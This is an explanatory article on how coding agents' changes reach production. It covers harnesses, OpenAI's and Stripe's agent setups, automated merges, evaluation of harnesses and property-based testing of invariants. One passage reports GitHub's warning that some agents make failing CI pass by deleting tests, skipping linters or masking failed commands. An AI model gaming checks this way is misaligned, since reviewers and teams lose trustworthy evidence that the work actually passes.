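# Coding agents inside a software team: harnesses, invariant-driven tests and automated merges

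## How does a change written by a coding agent reach production?

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a codebase (all the source code behind a product), edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. Well-known examples are OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. Software teams give these agents tasks that used to go to an engineer, such as fixing a bug or moving old code onto a new library, and get back a proposed change, usually with tests. On its way to production, the live system that customers use, the change goes through mostly the same steps as one written by an engineer: automatic checks, a colleague's review and a gradual release. Teams were using these steps to protect customers from engineers' mistakes long before coding agents existed.

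Until about 2024, AI programming tools mostly suggested the next few words or lines in the editor, and an engineer looked at each suggestion before accepting it. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that the company's engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions they saw. During 2025, the tools became able to run code as well as write it. An agent that can run the tests gets the error messages and can try again without a person's help. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on the company's use of its own models, dates the first upturn in output by the company's engineers to this change. In a separate study of Claude Code use up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

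### One small change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop's discount code SPRING10 takes ten percent off, but customers complain that they get an error when they type spring10. An engineer writes two sentences asking the agent to accept codes in any mix of upper and lower case and to add a test for it.

The agent searches for where the shop compares the typed code with the list of valid codes, reads the surrounding files, and edits the comparison to ignore case. It then writes a test, a short program that enters "spring10" and reports a failure unless the price drops, and runs it with the existing tests. If something fails, the agent reads the error and edits again. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes the same sequence in general terms, from a plain-language description through code, tests and bug fixes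 to a pull request. How well this works depends a good deal on the harness, which is what engineers call the instructions, tools and checks that the team has put around the model.

All of this happens on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main codebase untouched. When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase submitted for checks and review. The pull request shows the lines removed and added, along with a description of the change's purpose.

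Many pull requests from coding agents are not accepted. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 9,428 closed pull requests that five agents had produced in 489 popular Python projects on GitHub up to November 2025. The projects accepted 7,293 of them, or 77%. The rate ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex, though the gap may be due as much to who used each agent, and for what, as to the agents themselves. These projects are public, and acceptance rates may differ in a company's private codebase.

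The pull request for the discount codes starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic build, tests and other checks that run on each proposed change. A server takes a fresh copy of the code with the change applied, builds the program, and runs the full set of tests, perhaps several thousand. It may also run a linter (a program that flags suspicious or badly styled code) and measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. If any required check fails, the agent can read the log and push a correction.

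The files that configure CI usually sit in the same codebase as everything else, so an agent can edit them too. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that some agents get a failing run to pass by removing tests, skipping the linter, or adding shell code that makes a failed command count as a success. It advises reviewers to check changes to CI before reading any application code, and to block any that weaken CI without an explicit justification.

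The change then goes to review. GitHub describes the traditional loop as requesting a review, waiting for the code owner (the person or team responsible for that part of the code), and merging. A reviewer can give advice in comments, ask for changes, or record an approval, which the platform can count. The reviewer may be a colleague or a review agent, an AI system that examines a pull request and comments on, classifies or approves it.

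The reviewer matters more here than the size of the shop's change suggests. Years ago, someone set up two discount codes that differ only in case: "WELCOME" takes five percent off for new customers, and "welcome" takes forty percent off for staff. The new comparison treats them as one code. Nobody thought to test for this, so CI passes. The engineer who remembers the staff discount would quickly stop the change, but the agent could have found out about it only if someone had recorded it where the agent could read it. GitHub likewise says that agents in general lack the history of past failures and the operational constraints that teams never recorded in the codebase.

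Branch protection rules determine whether anyone has to review a change before it merges. The platform blocks the merge until the change meets the conditions in these rules. A typical rule for the main branch requires one approval from a code owner and a passing CI run. The team decides whether to require an approval and whose approval counts, but the platform can't confirm that the approver read the code.

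Once the conditions hold, someone merges the pull request, which makes it part of the main codebase. (Often the platform does this by itself when the last check finishes. If a colleague approved the change an hour earlier, that is only a convenience. An automated merge in the sense that matters for safety is one for which no person had to approve the change.)

After a change is merged, deployment builds the new version and puts it on the live servers. Careful teams do this gradually. They may send the new version to a small share of users first, which is called canarying, or put new behaviour behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off without another deployment. *The Pulse #113*, a Pragmatic Engineer newsletter issue on Google's engineering culture in 2024, reported that Google used both practices and very heavy automated testing, and still had engineers review AI-generated code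 before it shipped.

Suppose nobody at the shop remembered the staff code. The change goes out, and within the hour some new customers are paying forty percent less. An engineer investigates a dip in the chart of average order value, and the shop has a production incident, a failure in the live system that the company records and investigates. The quickest remedy is usually a revert, a later change that undoes the merged one. Reverts are easy because, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues note, GitHub keeps the history of the code and lets a team restore an earlier state. But a revert restores only the code. The shop has already sold those orders at the wrong price, and a faulty change that deleted customer records would do much worse damage. GitHub therefore tells reviewers to ask for a rollback plan before they approve a risky change.

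Researchers often use the number of reverts as a rough estimate of how many merged changes were faulty. The count may include sound changes that a team reverted because business requirements changed, and it may miss faulty changes that the team repaired with a later fix instead of reverting them.

Agents also help diagnose failures at this end of the path. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computing cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days. The company chose this example, so it is not a guide to the average incident.

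### Where a person can be absent

A team can take people out at any of six points along this path.

| Point on the path | A person is present when | A person is absent when |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the task | an engineer describes the problem | software passes an error report straight to the agent |
| Writing the tests | an engineer writes or checks them | the agent writes both the fix and the test of the fix |
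| Reviewing | a colleague reads the changed lines | only a review agent reads them |
| Approving | a colleague records an approval | branch protection accepts an agent's approval, or asks for none |
| Merging | someone presses the button | the platform merges once the conditions hold |
| Watching production | an engineer follows the release | monitoring software raises alarms or rolls back by itself |

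These absences differ a lot in weight. Losing the person at the merge button costs almost nothing if somebody has read and approved the change. Losing the person who writes the tests is easier to overlook and probably worse, because an agent that has misunderstood the task can write a test with the same misunderstanding in it. (GitHub suggests a partial remedy: require a new test that fails on the old code, so that the test at least shows the change did something.)

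Engineers already use AI tools at several of these points in their ordinary work. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, drew on 1,110 written answers from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025 about how AI had affected their work. Most were about generating code, looking things up, reviewing code and testing.

An agent can write a change, an agent can review it, and a team can merge it without a person's approval. Any of these can happen without the others, though public discussion tends to conflate them. An engineer can write a change by hand, have an agent review it, and then wait for a colleague to approve it. A team can let agents write nearly all of its code and still require a person to approve each pull request. A team can also let a hand-written documentation fix merge without anyone's approval.

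GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its platform now involve an agent, but it recommends agent review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for human review. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its codebase before they can merge. When the company ran that reviewer over past changes, it found that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That is a worthwhile result for a check that takes little human time, since Anthropic's own engineers had missed these bugs. However, Anthropic ran the analysis itself, on its own product, and doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised. People also still review code at the company, and the essay reporting this result describes their reviews as a new bottleneck.

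### How much of the code AI writes

The best-known figures cover only the writing of code. In April 2026, Google's chief executive said in *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026) that 75% of all new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the figure for 2024 at 25%. Pichai doesn't explain how the code was counted, so the 75% may include completions that an engineer accepted in the editor as well as whole changes by agents.

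Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merges, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers this conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes files generated by other software rather than typed by people. Its executives have also claimed 90% or more, a looser estimate that includes scripts and experimental code.

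Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the models whose work they are counting. In autumn 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputed the claim that AI was already writing 90% of Anthropic's code. A few months later, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a company-wide range of 70% to 90%.

The share of code attributed to AI can depend heavily on how it is defined. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI assistance was completing 50% of code characters at Google. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. By that formula, an engineer who accepts 100 suggested characters, types 100 and pastes 300 scores 50%. Including the pasted text in the denominator lowers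 the score to 20%. In October 2024, Google gave a figure of 25% of new code. The AI share is unlikely to have halved in four months while the tools were improving, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, lists claims from about a dozen firms and cautions that some refer to new code, others to shipped code or to work that AI only assisted. Chime, a financial company on the list, reported that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months. Fortune cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, conducted outside the companies, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that people in the United States put on GitHub. AI companies report much higher shares for their own code. That is roughly what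 one would expect if their engineers adopted the tools earliest, but functions on GitHub and lines in a private codebase are different units.

A share of lines is also a poor guide to how much work the agents have taken over, because one generated file of a thousand lines outweighs a hundred careful one-line repairs. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Neither company's percentage measures how much code merges without human approval. Google describes its AI-generated code as approved by engineers. Anthropic counts merged lines without specifying whether a person approved them, although its essay describes engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work.

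## What does a team build around an agent so that it can work in the codebase?

The online shop's team could have prevented the mix-up between its two discount codes by adding to the agent's harness. It could have described the staff code in a file that the agent reads before it starts work, or written an automatic check that fails whenever two codes match.

Some of the harness comes with the product. A team that installs Claude Code or Codex gets a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any task), tools for searching and editing files, and usually a routine that shortens the conversation when it outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) use "harness" to mean only this part. The team then adds rules, scripts, tests and access to logs for its own code. In *Harness engineering for coding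 agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, draws three circles, with the model in the middle, the product maker's harness around it, and the user's harness on the outside.

### Guides and sensors

Böckeler sorts the contents of the outer circle into guides and sensors, according to when they act. Guides act before the agent writes anything and make its first attempt more likely to be right. Sensors act on the agent's output afterwards, so that it can correct mistakes before a person looks at the work.

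Either kind of control can be computational or inferential. A computational control is an ordinary program, such as a linter or a test, and is fast and reliable. An inferential control relies on a language model's judgement. It costs more and its answer can change between runs, but it can deal with questions of meaning that a linter can't. The shop could have all four combinations.

| | Computational | Inferential |
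|---|---|---|
| Guide | a codemod, a script that rewrites every call to an old library in the new form | a line in the instruction file: discount codes are case-sensitive, and staff codes rely on it |
| Sensor | a test that fails if two active discount codes match | a review agent with instructions to look for changes to pricing |

Codemods, which are scripts that rewrite source code, are probably the least familiar of these. On the software engineering podcast SE Radio, Böckeler estimates that a codemod might do 80% or 90% of a large migration, leaving the model the cases that need some understanding of the code.

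She argues that a team needs both guides and sensors. An agent with only sensors makes and repairs the same mistake in every new task, while one with only guides has rules but gets no feedback on whether they worked.

The two can also overlap. Böckeler told SE Radio about a linter rule that limits function length, since coding agents tend to write very long functions. The standard message reports only that the function is over the limit. She replaced it with an instruction to consider whether the function does too many things and should be split. If the agent judges the length acceptable, it may raise the limit for that function, and the exception stays in the configuration where she can review it. Agents can also sort through linter warnings, which used to be so numerous that sorting them wasn't worth an engineer's time.

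Most of her examples concern tidy, maintainable code. Tools that existed long before coding agents dependably catch problems of this kind, such as duplicate code or missing test coverage. In her experience, neither kind of sensor reliably catches a misdiagnosed bug or a misunderstood instruction, which are more serious mistakes.

### A million lines with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of a harness built by a team at OpenAI. In late August 2025, the team started with an empty repository and a rule that no engineer would write code by hand. Codex was to write everything, including the product, tests, CI configuration, documentation and instructions for agents. Five months later, Lopopolo reported about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. The team had grown from three engineers to seven, and its product,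 a desktop application, had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside it. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lopopolo recalls that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked what it was missing instead of just telling it to try harder. They had it build the missing piece, then went back to the task.

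Their first attempt at instructions was one big AGENTS.md, a file that many coding agents load at the start of a session. Lopopolo gives several reasons why it failed. The file took up room in the context window that the task and the code needed. It marked so many things as important that the marking became meaningless. The rules went out of date and people stopped maintaining them, and a program couldn't easily check the file for gaps or stale entries.

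The team cut the file to about 100 lines that point to a directory of design documents, product specifications, plans and records of decisions, so the agent reads a document only when the task requires it. The team keeps these documents under version control next to the code. Linters and CI jobs check that the documents are current and correctly linked to each other. An agent also runs regularly to find descriptions that no longer match the code, and opens pull requests to fix them.

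Codex can use only what it can reach while it is running, so a decision recorded only in a chat thread has no effect on its work. Lopopolo's team therefore put even its customers' identities and its plans for the next twelve months into the repository.

An agent can't tell from documents whether its change works, however. As Codex produced more code, the engineers' time for testing became the bottleneck, so they made it possible to run a separate instance of the application for each change, from that change's own working copy of the code. Each instance has its own logs, performance measurements and traces (records of a request's path through the program), which disappear when the task ends. Codex can operate the interface through a browser's debugging tools, take snapshots before and after doing so, read the logs, correct the code and restart the application. It can therefore measure whether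 it has met a request such as "make startup take less than 800 milliseconds". The team regularly saw single runs last six hours or more, often overnight.

The code also has to follow a rigid structure. Each business area, such as the application's settings, has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Concerns that cut across areas, such as login and feature flags, enter through a single interface. Custom linters, which Codex also wrote, reject code that breaks these rules. Their error messages include instructions for fixing the violation, so the agent gets them when it needs them. Other linters enforce log formats, naming rules for data types and a maximum file size.

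The team had seven people, but Lopopolo told Latent Space that its repository had about 500 packages, a structure he would expect in a far larger organisation. Each engineer ran many agents at once, and the boundaries between packages kept the agents from interfering with each other's work. These rules govern how the code is arranged, and a team also needs rules to ensure that the program behaves correctly, for example that it never lets a balance go negative.

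For review, Codex first examines its own change, then requests reviews from other agents and revises until they are satisfied. Early on, this loop sometimes failed to finish because the writing agent acted on every comment and the reviewing agents kept commenting. The engineers then instructed reviewing agents to lean towards merging and to rank their concerns by severity, and allowed the writing agent to defer suggestions or argue against them. This got changes moving again, but it made a reviewer's approval weaker evidence that a change is good, since reviewers now approve more easily.

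Codex copies the patterns it finds in a codebase, including the poor ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote their preferences down as rules, for example that agents should use shared utilities instead of writing their own. They also scheduled background agents to look for code that breaks the rules. These agents grade the parts of the codebase and open small clean-up pull requests. A person can review most of these requests in under a minute, and they then merge automatically.

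Lopopolo applied the same habit to failures. When a missing timeout set off an alarm, he would ask Codex to add the timeout and to update the reliability documentation to require one for every network call. One host objected that a rule made this way can persist where it needs exceptions. Lopopolo answered that the prompts let agents push back, which leaves the exceptions to the agent's judgement.

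### Who merges, and why OpenAI lets agents do it

Codex often merges its own pull requests. Lopopolo writes that people may review a change but don't have to, and that few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. By the time of the Latent Space interview, most human review happened after merging. Lopopolo compared himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who reads a sample of the code to learn where the teams are struggling.

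People were still involved in some decisions. Symphony, a system the team later built to assign work to agents, can escalate a finished pull request to an engineer, who decides only whether it is good enough to merge. If it isn't, Symphony throws away the whole attempt and starts again, and the engineer tries to work out what the agent lacked.

Lopopolo justifies merging this way by noting that agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces few changes.

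The harm a bad merge does depends on both how quickly the team corrects it and how far the fault spreads before someone notices. In this team it couldn't spread far. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the desktop application had no continuous deployment, the practice of releasing each merged change automatically. A person decided when to cut a release, and a person had to approve a smoke test, a brief check that the main functions work, before the release went to users. Until then, a bad merge could sit harmlessly in the main codebase. At the discount shop, a bad merge is live within the hour, and a quick correction doesn't recover the money already lost. A team that copies OpenAI's merge policy without its release step takes a larger risk than OpenAI did.

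Lopopolo warns that the results depend on the structure and tooling of this repository and that other teams shouldn't expect them without a similar investment. The team doesn't know how well the design of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over several years. In the interview, he adds that the models still needed a lot of steering to turn a new product idea into a first version and to do the most difficult restructuring of existing code.

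Lopopolo describes the method in more detail than its results, and reports no defect rate, no count of reverts or incidents, and no comparison with a team that worked differently. The tenfold saving in time is the team's own estimate. The product was an internal beta, whose users are likely to tolerate more problems than paying customers would. OpenAI also sells the agent that did the work. The account does show that a small team can build and run a real application this way for five months.

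Even the figures for speed have become confused in retelling. Lopopolo gave 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and repeated the daily figure to Latent Space. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a summary of a later conference interview, reports that output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week, a twentyfold gain. If the starting figure was per day, it equals 17.5 per five-day week, and the gain is fourfold.

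Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, raised another objection within a week of OpenAI's post. She wrote that all the measures in the post serve internal quality and maintainability, and that it doesn't explain how the team verified that the product behaved correctly. This is slightly too strong, because Codex did reproduce bugs in the running application and record videos of the failure and the fix. But a video of one repaired path doesn't show that the others still work, and Lopopolo doesn't describe how the team decided what correct behaviour was. Böckeler's later article treats this as a generally unsolved problem. She finds that most people who give agents a lot of freedom write a specification, check that the agent's own tests pass, and test the rest by hand. She thinks this puts too much faith in AI-written tests.

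She also doubted how well the approach would work on old code. She compared adding such a harness to a messy codebase with running a code checker on a project for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts.

### Stripe's harness for an old codebase

The payments company Stripe has an old codebase of hundreds of millions of lines, mostly in Ruby, with many in-house libraries that no model will have been trained on. *Minions*, Stripe's two-part description of its internal coding agents, explains how the company set up agents to work in this codebase. An engineer typically starts a "minion" with a Slack message and gets back a pull request that has passed CI, without interacting with the agent in between. By March 2026, when InfoQ (2026) covered the system, minions accounted for more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week, none containing human-written code.

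Each minion works on a devbox, a type of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers already used and that is ready in about ten seconds. The devbox has no access to real customer data, production services or the open internet. The agent can therefore run commands without asking permission, because a mistake damages only one replaceable machine.

The steps follow what Stripe calls a blueprint, a program that mixes fixed steps with open ones. In an open step, the model decides how to implement the task or repair a failed test. Fixed steps, such as running the linters and pushing the branch, are ordinary code that doesn't call a model. An agent might skip an instruction to run the linter at the end, so the blueprint runs it every time, which also saves the cost of a model call.

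Stripe handles instructions much as OpenAI does. Rules that applied everywhere would fill the context window before the agent started work, so almost all rules are tied to a particular directory or file type, and the agent receives them when it gets there. Stripe also limits tools: its central server has nearly 500, from ticket look-up to code search, but minions get a small selection by default.

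The minion gets feedback from the quickest checks first. A local program picks the relevant linters and runs them in under five seconds. CI then runs a selection from more than three million tests and applies any automatic fixes those tests provide. The minion gets one chance to fix the remaining failures. After the second CI run, the branch goes back to the engineer whether or not the tests pass, because Stripe sees diminishing returns in letting a model keep trying.

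Stripe's success with old code only partly answers Böckeler's doubt, because the company had already spent years building fast environments, linters and tests for its human engineers, and the agents could use them. Böckeler observes in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* that a harness is hardest to build for old codebases that lack these things, even though they need it most.

OpenAI's and Stripe's harnesses are more alike than their merge policies. At Stripe, a person reviews every minion pull request before it merges, in a codebase that handles more than a trillion dollars of payments a year. Minions are still a small part of Stripe's AI-assisted work. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reported more than 57,000 other AI-assisted pull requests in March 2026, roughly ten times the number that minions merge in a month. Neither company says how many faults were discovered after merging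 or how many runs engineers abandoned.

### Finding out whether a change to the harness helped

Teams change their harnesses constantly and usually judge the result by impression. They can instead run the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of coding tasks, before and after each change. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) write that teams new to this tend to see the overall score move by a few points without knowing why. Mullen and Gunderman recommend adding behavioural evaluations, small tests of whether the agent takes a particular action. One of their tests gives an agent a question about the weather in a Californian town and fails if the agent answers without searching the web.

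Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting with one recent mistake, such as an agent declaring a task finished without running the tests, and writing a check for the missing step. Where there are several good ways to do a task, the check should test the outcome rather than require a particular sequence of tools, and another model may have to judge that outcome. The team runs the checks in batches and tracks the pass rate over time, because a model's behavior varies too much between runs for a single run to justify blocking a change. Mullen and Gunderman mainly want to catch a new prompt or model that makes the agent worse. They also keep the large benchmarks, since an agent can take every expected step and still write the wrong code.

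Liu and Han measured how much single runs vary. They ran seven models in three shipped harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and also repeated identical runs. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. A test on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen percentage points only about half the time, and detecting a difference of about five points 80% of the time took 445 tasks. Few teams have 445 suitable tasks from their own codebase, so many reported gains from a better harness could easily be luck.

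Scores did differ for particular pairings of harness and model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another. Costs also differed, by under 10% on some models and three- to fourfold on another. These results cover only the shipped part of the harness, on public benchmark tasks, so they don't show whether a team's own linters and documents are worth having.

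There is more direct evidence on instruction files, and it is discouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the instruction files that the projects' developers had written. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, well within what chance could produce, and raised costs by up to 19%. Agents did slightly worse with files they had generated themselves than with no file. They did follow the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the codebase, which agent makers recommend, didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

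In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex over 288 runs. Claude Code passed 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. The sample was so small that the study could have missed even a 30-point effect, though the observed differences were close to zero. In the near misses he examined, the agents mostly had the knowledge they needed but made engineering errors. A warning in one project's context file that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes did seem to help. Claude Code ran the full suite less often on that project and finished about 24% sooner, although this result rests on five tasks and Khatri only looked for the pattern afterwards.

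These results support OpenAI's decision to drop its giant instruction file. They also cast some doubt on whether the map that replaced it helps an agent find its way around. However, both studies count a task as solved when the tests pass, and code can pass every test while ignoring the team's conventions on logging or layering. Lopopolo claims that his documents and linters keep a codebase coherent over months, which a benchmark of separate tasks doesn't measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly advises that a short rule may be worth including if it prevents a known failure, and that a team that keeps a file after testing it should maintain it like any other configuration.

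Changing the machinery can sometimes matter much more than changing the instructions. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model fixed and changed how the harness handled a long conversation, so that it shortened old tool results as space ran out and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a very small context window of about 20,000 tokens (word fragments), these changes raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, they made almost no difference on the same benchmark. *Beyond the Model* (2026) adds components to a simple harness one at a time and also finds large but uneven effects on performance. Adding more components did not always help.

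Published research often can't settle such questions because it changes several things at once. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) examined 226 experiments that compared harnesses and found that 35 never varied the harness alone. Only 15 reported the exact version of every harness they used.

A finding about a harness also goes out of date when the model changes. Böckeler advises teams that have accumulated a lot of instructions to review them with each stronger model, since some will no longer be needed. For OpenAI's team, GPT-5.3 instead created more work. It could run commands in the background and was less likely than its predecessor to wait for slow builds. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team spent a week replacing its build system until a build took less than a minute.

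## How do engineers state invariants, and how does an agent turn them into tests?

Linters can keep an agent's code tidy, but they can't check whether an online shop charges the right amount. To automate that check, the team has to define the right amount in a form that a program can test. Engineers often do this with invariants, which are statements that must hold in every state or for every input of a program, such as "a balance is never negative".

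### Three rules for store credit

Suppose the shop starts giving store credit for returned goods. An engineer asks the agent for a function, `apply_credit(invoice, credit)`, that returns the amount still due and the credit left. For an invoice of 100 and a credit of 30, it should return (70, 0).

The agent could test the function with examples like this one, or check that a credit of 100 exactly pays off an invoice of 100. Both tests pass on a version that subtracts the credit from the invoice and sets the credit to zero. But with a credit of 130 against the same invoice, that version returns (-30, 0), so the customer owes a negative amount. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case has probably not considered it in the code either. The same is true of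 an agent that writes both the code and the tests.

A property-based test states a rule and has a tool generate many inputs in search of one that breaks it. For store credit, three rules are enough:

1. Neither result is negative.
2. The invoice and the credit fall by the same amount.
3. At least one of the results is zero.

Here is what four versions of the function might return for an invoice of 100 and a credit of 130.

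| Returned (due, left) | What the code did | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 30) | paid the invoice and kept the rest of the credit | none |
| (-30, 0) | subtracted the whole credit | 1: no negative results |
| (0, 0) | paid the invoice and threw away the rest of the credit | 2: equal falls |
| (100, 130) | nothing | 3: one result is zero |

The version that does nothing is the easiest to overlook. It satisfies the first two rules for every possible input, because it never produces a negative amount and it reduces the invoice and the credit by the same amount, zero. Only rule 3 requires the function to use as much of the credit as it can.

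For any non-negative invoice and credit, the three rules allow exactly one answer. Call the amount due D and the credit left L. By rule 2, invoice − D = credit − L, so D − L = invoice − credit. If the invoice is larger than the credit, D must be larger than L. One of them is zero and neither is negative, so L is zero and D is invoice − credit. If the credit is larger, the same reasoning makes D zero and L equal to credit − invoice. If the invoice and credit are equal, D equals L, and both are zero.

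Few sets of properties are this complete. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will pass a function that loses elements, so the test also has to check that the output contains the same elements as the input. Maaz and colleagues' post introduces the method with a sorting test that has this gap, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass it.

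### How the tool searches for a counterexample

In Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing library for Python, the test for store credit takes six lines.

```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=0), st.integers(min_value=0))
def test_apply_credit(invoice, credit):
    due, left = apply_credit(invoice, credit)
    assert due >= 0 and left >= 0
    assert invoice - due == credit - left
    assert due == 0 or left == 0
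```

The generators in the first line produce the inputs, here two whole numbers of at least zero. The three `assert` lines are the property. Hypothesis draws 100 pairs by default, calls the function on each pair, and checks the results. A pair that makes an assertion fail is a counterexample.

The first counterexample is often more complicated than necessary, such as an invoice of 48,213 and a credit of 90,177. The tool then shrinks it by trying simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail, until it can't find a simpler failing case. For the version that subtracts the whole credit, the simplest failing case is an invoice of 0 and a credit of 1, which gives (-1, 0). An engineer can see the mistake at once, and an agent gets a short, exact error to work from.

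The chance of finding a fault depends on how many inputs trigger it. Suppose each input triggers the fault with probability p, independently of the others. Then n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one triggers it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one input in a thousand triggers the fault, a test with 100 inputs finds it about 9.5% of the time, and a test with 10,000 inputs finds it more than 99.9% of the time.

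Changing how the tool picks inputs can help more than adding inputs. A version of `apply_credit` might fail only when the invoice and the credit are equal. If the tool picked both amounts uniformly from a million possible values, they would match about once in a million draws, and 10,000 inputs would have only a 1% chance of exposing the fault. If half of the draws instead took both amounts from the numbers 0 to 9, the amounts would match about once in twenty draws, and 100 inputs would almost certainly expose it.

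Real tools therefore don't sample uniformly. According to the Hypothesis documentation page *Domain and distribution*, the library's default distribution is designed to find bugs in as few runs as possible and is deliberately neither uniform nor realistic. Users choose which inputs are allowed, but the library controls how often each kind appears, partly because people are bad at guessing where the bugs will be. This makes the formula only a rough guide in practice. It remains exact when the generator can never produce an input that triggers the fault, because p is then zero and no number of runs will help.

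### Common kinds of property

Most properties belong to a small number of kinds, which engineers and agents can use as a checklist when they look at unfamiliar code.

| Kind | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Round trip | saving an invoice and loading it again gives the same invoice |
| Conservation | an invoice and the credit applied to it fall by the same amount |
| Idempotence | cancelling an order twice has the same effect as cancelling it once |
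| Comparison with a reference | the new price calculator gives the same total as the old one |
| Relation between two runs | changing the order of items in the basket doesn't change the total |
| Rule over a sequence of operations | after any series of purchases, refunds and credits, no customer's credit is negative |

For a rule over a sequence, the generator produces a list of operations, and the test checks the rule after each one. This can reveal faults that no single operation shows, such as a refund that is correct by itself but pays out twice if the customer has already cancelled the order. (Engineers extend the same idea to whole systems with simulation and formal specifications.)

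The security firm Trail of Bits publishes *Property-Based Testing*, a set of instructions that a team can install in Claude Code. It ranks properties by strength, from "the program doesn't crash" up to round trips and comparisons with a reference, and tells the agent to use the strongest that the code supports. It also warns against tests that repeat the code. For example, if the agent's test and `apply_credit` both calculate the amount due as "invoice minus credit, or zero if that is negative", the test will pass even if the formula is wrong. The three rules avoid this because they determine the answer without prescribing how to calculate it.

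### Why engineers wrote so few properties

The method is much older than coding agents. Claessen and Hughes published QuickCheck, the Haskell tool that popularised it, in 2000, and most major languages now have something similar. Even so, only about 4% of Python programmers used Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, in 2021.

*Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses property-based testing heavily. Even there, 16 of the 30 said that writing properties slowed them down, and one thought the most common failure was not knowing which properties to test. One described a server whose nuanced answers followed no obvious rule. Others struggled with code that keeps hidden state between calls or depends on outside systems. An engineer can often tell at a glance whether one output is right, but turning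 that judgement into a general rule is much harder.

The interviewees mostly used properties where a rule was easy to see. Seventeen had compared their code with a reference, and eleven had tested round trips. Writing generators was also a burden. Any two non-negative numbers work for `apply_credit`, but random characters almost never form a valid postal address or XML document, so engineers had to write code that builds them. Eleven admitted they thought less than they should about whether their passing tests had tried the right inputs.

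Properties were often worth the effort of writing them. Ten of the 30 interviewees said their property-based tests had found bugs that other methods missed. Eighteen said properties were valuable in code review, where one short rule can replace pages of examples. The interviewees were mostly experienced users who liked the method, and the interviewers do research on it, so the study probably shows it in a favourable light, which makes the difficulties it reports more convincing.

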